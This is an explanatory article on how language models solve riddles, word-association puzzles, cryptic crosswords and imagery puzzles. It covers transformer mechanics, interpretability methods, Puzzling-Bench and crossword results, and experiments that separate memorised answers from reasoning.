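# How language models solve visual puzzles and riddles, and why the algorithm is still unknown

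## What are these puzzles, and what happens when a model answers one?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. These systems can answer riddles, word-association puzzles and picture puzzles, including some written after the model's training ended. Nobody programmed a method for this, and researchers have not yet established which method the models learned.

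This section uses three short puzzles as examples. In one, the reader imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left, and attaches a capital J at the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. The flat side of the D faces down, its curve makes the canopy, and the J makes the shaft and handle. Finke, Pinker and Farah devised this puzzle to study imagination in people (*Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, 1989). McCarty and Morales gave it to language models, along with dozens of new puzzles in the same form (*Artificial Phantasia*, 2025).

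Another is an old riddle. A cowboy rides into town on Friday, spends three days there, and leaves on Friday. How can that be? Friday is the name of his horse. The solver has to give up the obvious reading of "Friday" as a weekday, which also changes "on" from marking a date to meaning "on the back of". *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) pairs this riddle with an altered version that has no trick, in which the cowboy leaves on Monday.

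The last comes from the Remote Association Test, which gives three words and asks for a fourth that goes with each of them. For cottage, Swiss and cake, the answer is cheese (cottage cheese, Swiss cheese, cheesecake). According to the norms in *Analysis of English free association network reveals mechanisms of efficient solution* (2020), 96% of people solve this one within 15 seconds. In the same norms, 25% solve change, circuit and cake (short), and 12% solve break, bean and cake (coffee). "Cake" alone therefore fits at least three answers, and solvers need the other two clues to tell which is right.

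The parts of all three puzzles, such as capital letters, umbrellas, cowboys and cheesecake, appear many times in the English text used to train models. The combination may still be new to a model, because anyone can write another puzzle of the same kind in a few minutes. The cowboy and cheese answers are much easier to check than to find.

These puzzles have no agreed procedure that leads to the answer. In long addition, by contrast, you line up the digits, add the rightmost column, carry if the sum exceeds nine, then move one column left and repeat. Each step determines the next, and the procedure works for any two numbers. Instructions for the cheese puzzle might start with "think of words that go with cottage", but that doesn't specify which words to consider, in what order, or when to stop. The umbrella puzzle has no agreed procedure either. In *Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large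 Language Models*, McCarty and Morales (2026) treat it as an open question whether solving it requires a mental image or whether language and reasoning would be enough.

Even if a programmer wrote a program that solves such puzzles, there would be no particular reason to think that a language model works the same way. Riddles have no textbook methods, so researchers have no known procedure to look for when they study how a model solves one. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend studying models on tasks such as finding a route through a network of points, where researchers can compare the model's behaviour with several textbook search methods from computer science.

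### From the question to the word "cheese"

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Suppose someone asks one, "Which word goes with cottage, Swiss and cake?"

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common words are often a single token, while rarer ones are split into several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that lets non-experts look inside models. Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, called an activation. At first, the activation at the "cake" position holds little more than the token's identity. A stack of layers then revises it, and each layer has two parts.

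The first part, attention, moves information between token positions. At the "cake" position, it computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key at every position it can access. To compare them, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the square root of the lists' length. A function called softmax then turns the results into weights that sum to one, with larger weights for better matches. Attention uses these weights to mix the positions' contents and adds the result to the activation at "cake". Each layer has many units called attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own queries and keys.

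In these models, attention at each position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The activation at "cottage" therefore contains nothing about "Swiss" or "cake" at any layer. The model can combine all three clues only at "cake", the last of them, or at later tokens.

The second part of a layer is the feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. It expands the activation into a longer list, applies a simple function to each entry (in the original design, replacing negative numbers with zero), and compresses the result back to the old length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, draws a rough distinction between the two parts: attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward layers often transform it and retrieve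 facts.

Neither part overwrites the activation. Both add to it. If h stands for the activations as they enter a layer, and one leaves out some rescaling, the layer returns

h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h))

This running total is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it, so the final activation at a position is the starting activation plus what each layer added.

At the end of each forward pass, the model multiplies the final activation by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix. This gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In an invented example, if "cheese" scored 12, "cream" scored 10 and everything else scored far lower, "cheese" would get a probability of about 88% and "cream" about 12%. The software picks a token from this distribution and adds it to the text.

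The transformer architecture allows two explanations of how a model gets from the clues to the answer. In one, the feed-forward layers add associations to each clue, such as cheese, garden and industry to "cottage", and cheese, army and chocolate to "Swiss". Attention then carries these associations to the end of the question, where "cheese" has the most support because it comes from all three clues. In the other, the model has stored this very puzzle with its answer. This is plausible because the puzzle is so widely used; *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) uses it as the worked example in a prompt for language models.

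### Pictures and written reasoning

Some models also accept images. A separate network, the image encoder, cuts the picture into small squares called patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the encoder then uses attention to add information from the other patches to each patch's list. The language model processes the resulting lists, called visual tokens, in sequence with the text.

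*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches. It then averages neighbouring patches in blocks of sixteen, which leaves 256 visual tokens, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A last step converts these tokens to the same length as the language model's activations, and they go into the prompt beside the words. When someone types the umbrella puzzle in words, the model doesn't use the image encoder, because there is no image to process.

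Each forward pass yields one token, which the software appends to the text before running the model again. Many current models write a long stretch of text, called written reasoning or a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This changes what they can compute, because one forward pass has a fixed number of layers and can carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. A longer question gives the pass more positions to work on in parallel but no more layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that writes T tokens runs T passes in sequence, linked by those tokens.

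The links matter because a result that first appears in a late layer cannot get back to an early layer within the same pass. Attention lets a later position use what earlier positions have computed, but only in the same layer or higher ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes written reasoning as the model's working memory because putting a result into words is the only way to send it from later layers back to earlier ones. Suppose a model works out in a late layer that the turned D has its flat side down. If it writes "flat side down, curve on top", those words enter at the first layer on the next passes, and the model can use all its layers to add the J.

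*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) calculates that one written token carries at most about 17 bits when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. The activation used to choose that token may consist of thousands of numbers. So the written words can be necessary for an answer and still leave out most of what went into choosing them. A puzzle may need no written steps if the model has enough layers to solve it in one pass.

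### What it would mean to know the algorithm

Eberle and colleagues define an algorithm in the usual way, as a finite set of rules or operations that turns inputs into outputs. By this definition, the forward pass is an algorithm, and anyone with the model's files can list its operations. But that list would not explain how the model gets from cottage, Swiss and cake to cheese, the way a schoolbook explains how to add.

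The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves. The algorithmic level is how the system solves it: which representations it uses and which steps it takes. The implementation level is the physical parts or software that carry out those steps. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models.

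Marr's example was a cash register. It computes addition, which we can tell from the outside, for instance because the order of the items doesn't change the total. But we can't tell from this which steps it follows. One register might add column by column and carry, while another might start from zero and count up one penny at a time. Both would give the same total for every bill, and either could be made of gears or chips. But the counting register would slow down as prices rose, while the column register would slow down only as prices gained digits.

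For the cheese puzzle, the computational level is the task of finding a word that forms a common phrase with each clue. One algorithm would go through the words that follow "cottage" and discard those that don't fit "Swiss" or "cake". Another would let each clue add to the score of every word associated with it, then pick the word with the highest total. A third would look up the puzzle in a store of known puzzles. All three return "cheese". The implementation level covers which attention heads and feed-forward layers carry out the steps. When researchers call the algorithm unknown, they mean the level between these two, which is the steps the model follows to get from the clues to the answer.

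Errors can reveal the steps a system uses, as the speed of the cash register does. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was asked to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. A procedure that counted letters one by one would be about as accurate for 29 as for 30. So although GPT-4 often gave the correct count, it cannot have been only counting.

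### Why having all the weights is not enough

Programmers wrote the steps of older rule-based programs themselves and could look them up, but a language model develops its steps during training, without anyone choosing a method for riddles. The model's weights, also called parameters, are numbers that set how strongly its internal parts affect each other, and they start with random values. The model then predicts the next token in one snippet of text after another. After each prediction, a separate procedure nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the right token slightly more probable. The model works well after trillions of these predictions.

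The companies that make many of the leading models keep the weights private, but anyone can download an open model and record every activation as it runs. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* says that this is more data than any neuroscientist has about a brain, and that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". A full record of the cheese puzzle would list billions of multiplications and additions. It would be a perfect description at Marr's implementation level, but it would not help anyone predict the answer to break, bean and cake without running the model again.

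The numbers also carry no labels. Individual units often respond strongly to several unrelated things, as Barez and colleagues explain, and a single idea may be spread across many units and layers. Researchers therefore may not find a single unit that stands for cheese, which would let them trace what switches it on. Because the residual stream is a sum, they can work out roughly how much each component added to the score of "cheese", but this doesn't reveal the rule that produced those contributions.

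So researchers need tools that turn activations into something they can interpret, and three of them come up again and again.

A probe is a small decoder that researchers train to read one piece of information from a model's activations. They might train one to tell, from the activation at "cake", whether the missing word is a food. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it.

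The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activation, as if that layer were the last, and lists the tokens that score highest. In one example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens is applied at layer 20 to the activation at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. These readings can be misleading because middle layers may store information in a different format from the last layer. A newer method, the Jacobian lens of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for this. With either lens, finding "cheese" at "cottage" would not be evidence that the model had begun to solve the cheese puzzle, because "cheese" is a likely next word after "cottage" in any text.

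In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model runs and check whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Lincroft and colleagues copy an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and the answer switches from Rome to Paris, so the copied activation was enough to produce the new answer in that setting. To run the same test on the word puzzles, researchers would copy the activation at "cake" from the question whose answer is "cheese" into the question about "break" and "bean", and check whether the answer changes from "coffee" to "cheese".

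### The candidate explanations

There are four possible accounts of the middle level. In retrieval, the model matches the question to exact wording, a type of riddle or a looser structure it learned from training text, and the answer comes from that match. In parallel weighing, the model raises and lowers the scores of several interpretations at once, such as Friday the horse and Friday the weekday, within a single forward pass. In composition, the model computes an intermediate result it never states, such as the dome shape of the turned D, and uses it to compute the answer. In search in written reasoning, the model writes out possible answers, tests them against the clues and drops the ones that fail, over many forward passes.

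The four can work together. A model might retrieve the general trick that a weekday in a riddle can be a name, then weigh that reading against the ordinary one. A model may also treat the three puzzles differently. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found models following different procedures for variations of the same simple task, such as arithmetic, in ways that seem arbitrary.

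## How well do models solve puzzles they have not seen before?

The best current models solve most of the riddles that people write for each other, and they solve cryptic crosswords faster than human champions. Some of these puzzles appeared after the models' training ended, so memorized answers can't explain every success.

The broadest evidence comes from Puzzling Stack Exchange, a website where people post puzzles for others to solve. The poster already knows the answer and marks the correct reply. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects 23,777 of these puzzles from 2014 to 2026. A third of them have a picture in the question, and withholding the pictures lowered the two best models' scores by 24 and 35 percentage points on a sample of 100. The main test uses 255 puzzles that need only text.

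Nine models attempted all 255 puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved the most, with 74.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 66.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the fewest, with 28.3%. If an answer didn't match the puzzle author's word for word, another language model judged whether it was correct. About half of the correct answers were accepted this way. Using two other judges instead changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points.

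GPT-6.1 solved 84% of the puzzles tagged as riddles but only 55% of those tagged "enigmatic", a tag the site uses for puzzles that don't spell out what the solver has to do. Sharma and colleagues call plain riddles "the solved genre". That is fair for the nine models as a group, since 72 of the 75 riddles that all nine completed were solved by at least one model. But Opus 5.5 on its own solved only 67% of riddles.

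All nine models solved a riddle about what begins "eternity" and ends "time" and "space" (the letter E). Only GPT-6.1 solved the riddle whose answer is "infinite". Its clues describe overlapping parts of the word: "inf", a mathematical term for a kind of lower limit; "fini", French for finished; and "nite", which sounds like night. Opus 5.5 answered "unlimited", which fits the meaning of the whole word but not the clues to its parts.

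Of the 193 puzzles that all nine models completed, 17 were solved by none of them. Several hide information in how they are presented. Three involve steganography, which conceals a message in something that looks innocent, such as the first letters of the lines in a story. Five are mathematical. At least one of the 17 may not be a real failure. The solver must name something that is gone before you know it and yet goes on and on. The author's answer was "pi/pie", but both top models answered "time", which seems to fit about as well.

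### Memory or harder puzzles?

The site has been public since 2014, with each answer on the same page as its puzzle, so a model could have learned many of the answers in training. To check this, Sharma and colleagues compared scores on puzzles from 2020 or earlier with scores on the 56 puzzles posted from 1 May 2026 onwards. Every model scored lower on the newer puzzles.

| Model | 2020 or earlier | From 1 May 2026 | Drop in points | Training cutoff stated by the developer |
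|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76.7% | 66.7% | 10 | before May 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 60.7% | 6 | June 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 56.0% | 8 | before May 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 10 | before May 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.3% | 53.6% | 8 | before May 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | 56.5% | 32.0% | 24 | June 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.9% | 36.5% | 18 | before May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 49.7% | 33.9% | 16 | June 2026 |
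| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.6% | 19.6% | 10 | before May 2026 |

But 56 puzzles is a small sample. The standard error of a score is roughly how much the score would vary if the researchers had drawn different puzzles. For a proportion p on n puzzles, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GPT-6.1, this gives about 3.3 points on the 163 older puzzles and 6.3 points on the 56 new ones. The standard error of the difference is √(3.3² + 6.3²), or about 7 points. Researchers usually allow two standard errors either way, so the true change could be anything from a drop of 24 points to a rise of 4.

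Only the three largest drops (Grok 4.7, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5) are more than twice their standard error. Two of those models have a stated training cutoff of June 2026, so their training data may include the "new" puzzles.

All nine models answered the same 56 puzzles, so all their scores could have fallen because those puzzles happened to be hard. If memory were the main cause, the three models with June cutoffs should have dropped less than the other six, since they may have seen the May puzzles in training. Instead they dropped more, by 15 points on average against 11. This comparison doesn't support the memory explanation, but it is weak evidence, because three models are very few and a June cutoff doesn't guarantee that a puzzle from May got into the training data.

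A larger sample would shrink the standard errors, but it wouldn't show whether a drop came from models remembering the older puzzles or from the new puzzles being harder.

The lack of a drop in scores on newer material doesn't rule out memorization either. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of question written from the same collection of mathematics and physics papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after the models' training cutoffs. On multi-step questions that a language model wrote from the papers, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher for papers published after their cutoffs.

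Zhang and colleagues then took 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked as the most influential document for 78% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 18% of the rewritten ones. So a model may show no advantage on older material even when its training data included the source of the questions.

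The effect of exposure is clearest when the answer is a fact that the model has either read or not. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models on forecasting questions and found that accuracy was 5 to 26 points higher for events settled before the cutoff. *ORQA* (2026) tested professional knowledge and found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items from after their cutoffs, though one of the newest models had only three such items. Puzzles fall between these two cases, because "infinite" is a common word but its link to that particular set of clues may exist on only one web page.

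### Hints and shared failures

Puzzle writers on the site sometimes add hints. Sharma and colleagues removed the hints from the 40 test puzzles that had them and reran the two best models. On these puzzles, GPT-6.1 fell from 55% to 45% and Opus 5.5 from 50% to 35%. Most of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints, where accuracy fell by 24 and 26 points. The samples are very small, and the overall drops amount to a net loss of four puzzles for GPT-6.1 and six for Opus 5.5. On puzzles without hints, which were the same in both runs, accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points.

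If a model had memorized a puzzle and its answer, it should usually be able to recall the answer from the question alone. The improvement from hints suggests that the models did something else on at least a few puzzles, but it doesn't show what. A hint could raise the score of one interpretation, supply a missing intermediate step, or rule out a wrong guess in written reasoning. It could even make the prompt match the original web page more closely, since that page included the hints.

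The models also tend to fail on the same puzzles. Opus 5.5 failed on 73% of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 failed on, compared with 28% of all the puzzles that the nine models completed. This may be because the models use similar methods, but they also learned from much of the same text, and some puzzles are harder for any solver. People who learned to solve crosswords in different ways would probably also get stuck on many of the same clues.

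### Cryptic crosswords

Cryptic crosswords provide a larger set of new puzzles. A cryptic clue contains a definition of the answer and a separate set of instructions for building it, disguised as an ordinary phrase. *DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives the example "Note invested in aluminium raised capital (4)". The note is MI, from do-re-mi, and the chemical symbol for aluminium is AL. Putting MI inside AL gives AMIL. "Raised" means the letters run upwards in a vertical entry, which gives LIMA, the capital of Peru.

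Chatterjee's program, Darmok, competed unofficially in the Times Crossword Championship in London in October 2026. It solved all 210 clues in the seven puzzles without a mistake, and was faster than every human competitor in every round. It completed the final in 6 minutes 52 seconds, while the human champion took 10 minutes 5 seconds. A year earlier, according to PuzzCulture's *Darmok* (2026), it had stopped with one clue unsolved in a semifinal puzzle.

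Darmok combines several language models with a conventional program. The program first sends each clue separately to two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. It accepts answers that Gemini proposes or that two models agree on, unless they clash with a crossing word that has at least as much support. It then writes the accepted words into the grid, which fills in some letters of the remaining answers. It asks about those clues again, this time with a third model and a pattern of known letters, such as P?U?E?I?E for PAUPERIZE. If 100 or fewer dictionary words fit the pattern, it lists them in the prompt. Meanwhile, GPT-6 Astra works on the whole puzzle, and the program uses its answers to fill gaps.

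Crossing letters help. In a test on 463 clues, the models solved 44% to 64% of the clues where more than 100 dictionary words still fitted. Their success rates were 33 to 50 percentage points higher where the letters left 100 words or fewer. But those were different clues, and the models also got the list of words, so the letters may not explain the whole gap. In another comparison, 71 clues had gone unsolved without any letters, and Darmok solved 63 of them once it supplied the crossings. Some of these might have been solved on a second try without the letters.

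Even so, the models can answer most clues without seeing any crossing letters. In the last 43 daily puzzles before the championship, Darmok accepted three quarters of its answers in the first round, before the models had seen any of those letters. When Chatterjee switched off the later rounds that use crossings, the score on the 463 clues fell only from 461 to 448.

GPT-6 Astra could solve the championship puzzles accurately without the surrounding program. Chatterjee gave it each of the seven puzzles in a single prompt, three times, and it completed all 21 attempts without an error, in a median time of 4 minutes 32 seconds. The program did protect against breakdowns. During the live final, Gemini slowed so badly that 23 of its first 30 requests timed out, and the other models supplied 17 of the 30 answers.

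GPT-6 Astra could still have used the crossing letters, because the prompt included the grid. Darmok enforces them in code that anyone can read, but whether and how GPT-6 Astra checks them is part of what researchers are trying to explain. Another model, Gemini 4 Argon, ran out of tokens on 6 of its 21 attempts, and its saved reasoning kept returning to the possible crossing letters of one or two difficult clues. So at least one model does something in written reasoning similar to what Darmok's program does in code.

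The crosswords also give better evidence about whether models rely on memorised answers. Darmok solved 3,844 of 3,876 clues (99.2%) in daily puzzles that The Times published after the training cutoffs of all its models. Chatterjee also had a check on difficulty, which Puzzling-Bench lacks. Of 16 test puzzles, 13 appeared before Claude Fable 5's cutoff and three after it. On the first round, Claude solved 78.5% of the clues in the older puzzles and 83.9% in the newer ones. Gemini could not have memorised any of the 16, because its training ended before they appeared. Its score rose by a similar amount, from 69.4% to 75.9%, so the newer puzzles were probably easier. There is no sign that memorisation helped Claude much, though with only 87 clues in the newer puzzles, a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

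### Three senses of "new"

A publication date shows that a puzzle's text is new, but it is much weaker evidence that the puzzle is new in a way that matters for explaining how the model solves it.

Some puzzles are new only in their wording. Suppose someone rewrites the cowboy riddle so that a sailor leaves on Tuesday, and Tuesday is his boat. A model that solves this version can't be relying on the exact words of the original, but it may still be recalling the old riddle and changing the details. The 56 recent puzzles don't rule this out, because people sometimes repost old riddles in altered form.

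Other puzzles combine familiar parts in a new way. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines compositionality as the ability to systematically recombine previously learned elements to handle new inputs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) gives a simple example with two operations. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Applying both turns APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. A model might have been trained on each operation separately but never on the two together.

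The umbrella puzzle and most cryptic clues are new in this sense, so a model that solves them must have done more than look up a stored answer. But it may still have recalled a general method for solving that type of puzzle. For example, the "infinite" puzzle is a Riley riddle, a known type that gives clues to parts of a word, and a model that knows the type only has to work out the parts.

The hardest test is a puzzle whose trick no earlier puzzle has used. Solving it would be the strongest evidence against retrieval, since the model would have no riddle type to match. But it is very hard to show that a trick is new, because someone would have to check that nothing like it appears anywhere in the training text, including in jokes and advertisements, and developers of the leading models mostly keep that text private.

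One way around this is to control what a model practises. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of mathematical skills, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each skill separately, and then tested it on problems that needed both. It improved at each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to the combined problems. On problems where the practised strategy no longer worked and the model needed a different one, its accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. These results are weak evidence about what GPT-6.1 can do. The researchers also didn't control what the model had read before their training, but they did know which combinations the extra training left out.

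The riddles and crosswords published after the models' training cutoffs mostly combine familiar parts in new ways. Crossword setters, for example, write new clues using a fairly small stock of devices, such as anagrams, reversals and hidden words. Models solve Times crosswords almost without error, and the best model solves about two thirds of the recent Puzzling-Bench puzzles. This suggests that models can put known parts together in new ways, but it is still unknown whether they can work out a new kind of trick.

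### Why the score doesn't reveal the method

A solver can answer a cryptic clue in two ways. It can build LIMA from the note and the aluminium, or it can think of a four-letter capital that fits the crossing letters without working out the rest of the clue. Both methods give the same answer, so even a perfect score on 21 attempts doesn't show which one the model used.

Mistakes can be more informative, as they were with GPT-4's letter counting. In one championship clue, the solver had to find the word CONTEST and change its S to an X to get CONTEXT. On two separate attempts, Gemini 4 Argon identified both the word and the change but still answered CONTEST. It seems to have followed the instructions except for the last step.

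Darmok made a different kind of mistake on a harder weekly crossword that uses obscure words. The clue built HALLOA from HALL, O and A, but Darmok entered the more familiar spelling, HOLLOA. The wrong letter was in a square that no other word crossed. The clue's instructions gave an A there, so the models probably got the word from its definition and then made the instructions fit. If the setter had chosen the familiar spelling, the same process would have produced a correct answer.

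## Could the answers be retrieved from training text?

Riddles and their answers are common online, so a model may have learned many of these pairs during training. This makes retrieval the simplest of the four explanations. But "retrieval" can mean at least three different processes, and evidence against one may not rule out the others.

In exact recall, the model has learned a specific riddle and its answer, and the wording of the question prompts it to recall the answer. People do this when they say "the horse" before the speaker has finished the cowboy riddle.

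In type matching, the model recognises the kind of riddle and applies the trick that usually goes with it. Many riddles use an ordinary word as a name, and many describe an object as if it were alive and end with "What am I?" A model that has read hundreds of each kind could solve a new one by filling in the details.

In structure matching, the parts of the question relate to each other as the parts of many training texts do. The question may share few words with those texts, and those texts need not be riddles. For example, "rides out on" appears in sentences about horses, trains and dates, and the model would use whichever pattern best fits the rest of the question.

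| Puzzle | Exact recall | Type matching | Structure matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous riddle | Correct | Correct | Usually correct |
| Same wording, trick removed | Gives the old answer | Gives a trick answer, old or new | Could go either way |
| New puzzle, familiar trick | Fails | Correct | Usually correct |
| New puzzle, new kind of trick | Fails | Forces an old trick onto it | Correct if other texts share the structure |

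All three predict success on famous riddles, so a good score on those doesn't help us choose between them. But models also solve many riddles and crosswords published after their training ended, so exact recall can't be the whole explanation.

Better performance on familiar material also isn't enough to show that models retrieve answers from training text, because people do better on familiar material too. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests both models and people on Dutch word puzzles, both did better when the answer was a familiar word.

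Removing a riddle's trick while keeping its wording makes it a better test, because a model that relies on exact recall or type matching should then make a particular kind of mistake.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the obvious answer became the right one. "What do you call a fly without wings?" (a walk) became a question about a fly with wings (a fly). A riddle about something that has cities but no houses (a map) became one about something that has cities, houses, forests, trees, water and fish (Earth).

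Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, for a total of 5,400 responses. The prompt called the questions "word problems" and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. One hundred adults recruited at Princeton University also each answered six questions on paper, three of each kind.

| | Genuine riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
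| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Every model did worse on riddles altered to remove the trick, while people did much better. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to the altered riddles, the models had looked for a trick. People's mistakes on the genuine riddles were more mixed, and 57.6% of them came from taking the question too literally.

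The models' mistakes fit both exact recall and type matching. The researchers labeled each answer "inventive" or "literal", but an inventive answer could be the original riddle's answer or a trick the model made up.

The models had also probably read many of the genuine riddles before. Most human participants were probably seeing them for the first time, since the researchers had to remove only eight responses from people who already knew the riddle. The models' lead on genuine riddles is therefore a poor measure of whether they are better than people at working out a trick.

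The models' mistakes could be sensible guesses, since nearly every question in this style in the training text did have a trick, and "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues accept that this may be rational inference, but argue that the models are still responding to how the question looks and not to what it requires. For identifying the algorithm, the two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because a learned expectation that riddles have tricks is type matching.

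### Testing what the models remember

To find out how much the models had memorised, the researchers gave them the first 40% of the words in each genuine riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. A model that was not trained on a riddle can guess a closing "How is that possible?" but is unlikely to reproduce the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles nearly verbatim. All nine models completed the one that begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears" (the answer is an echo).

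The researchers then compared each model's recall of a riddle with its accuracy on both versions. When recall was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) were 1.43 times as high on the original riddle and 0.76 times as high on the altered one. Starting from the average scores, accuracy would rise from about 85% to 89% on the original and fall from about 51% to 44% on the altered version.

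This is hard to explain without exact recall. If the models computed each answer from the question alone, memorizing the original shouldn't have made the altered version harder.

But a change of a few points is small compared with the 34-point gap between the two kinds of question. Qwen3.5 reproduced only one of the 30 riddles nearly verbatim, yet its accuracy still fell from 73.5% to 50.7% when the tricks were gone. Some of that drop may come from type matching. Some may come from a looser form of recall, since Qwen3.5 closely paraphrased many of the other riddles and may have learned their answers without memorizing the exact wording.

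Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It had memorized as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but it used inventive reasoning on only about 3% of the altered ones, compared with 78% for Claude. So a model can memorize a riddle without applying the stored answer where it no longer fits. The experiment doesn't show what in Gemini's processing responded to the changed words.

### Does extended reasoning help?

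A model that writes out its reasoning might notice that the cowboy leaves on a different day, but Fascendini and colleagues say none of the 5,400 responses used a thinking or extended-reasoning mode. They switched it off for Qwen3.5, whose long responses kept timing out, and used default settings for the other models.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) classes Gemini 2.5 Pro as a thinking model, so under those defaults it and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done some reasoning that the researchers didn't see. But reasoning alone wouldn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 47% on the altered riddles.

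Other researchers have tested reasoning models on altered puzzles, though not on these 30 pairs. Malek and colleagues took 97 famous logic puzzles and made small edits that made the answers obvious. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

The chameleons can't all end up the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the three counts always leave different remainders when divided by three. If only one colour were left, the other two counts would both be zero and have the same remainder. The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so every purple one can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

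Reasoning models did better on the edited puzzles but still made many mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't write extended reasoning, fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6% on the easy versions. OpenAI's reasoning models fell less, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%.

These mistakes give clearer evidence of exact recall than the riddles do, because the researchers compared the models' solutions with the solutions to the original puzzles. On 22 of the 97 easy puzzles, o1 reached a wrong answer through a solution almost identical to the original. Some correct answers also showed recall. On the chameleon puzzle, o1 repeated the argument about remainders, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming the same colour, and answered "yes" without describing the obvious pairing.

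Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles, changing the setting but keeping the logic, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models scored higher on the rewritten versions than on the ones that resembled the famous puzzle. Accuracy rose from 50% to 59% for o1 and from 75% to 80% for o3. Five points is only about three puzzles, but all nine models improved, which suggests that the familiar wording was part of the problem.

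New wording can lower a model's score even when the original solution still applies. In *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, Beyer and Reed (2025) used two famous grid puzzles in which the solver works out facts such as who lives in which house and owns which pet. They replaced the items but kept the logic the same. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini filled in the original "Einstein" puzzle almost perfectly, but their scores fell close to the 20% expected from random guessing when all five categories of item were replaced. Replacing items with others of the same kind, such as yellow with azure, had a similar effect. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 kept a high score with up to two categories replaced, but its score fell when more were replaced.

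Familiar wording may prompt a model to recall a stored solution, which helps when the solution still applies and interferes when it doesn't. This would explain the results of both experiments. Reasoning seems to weaken the effect without removing it, at least in models from 2024 and early 2025.

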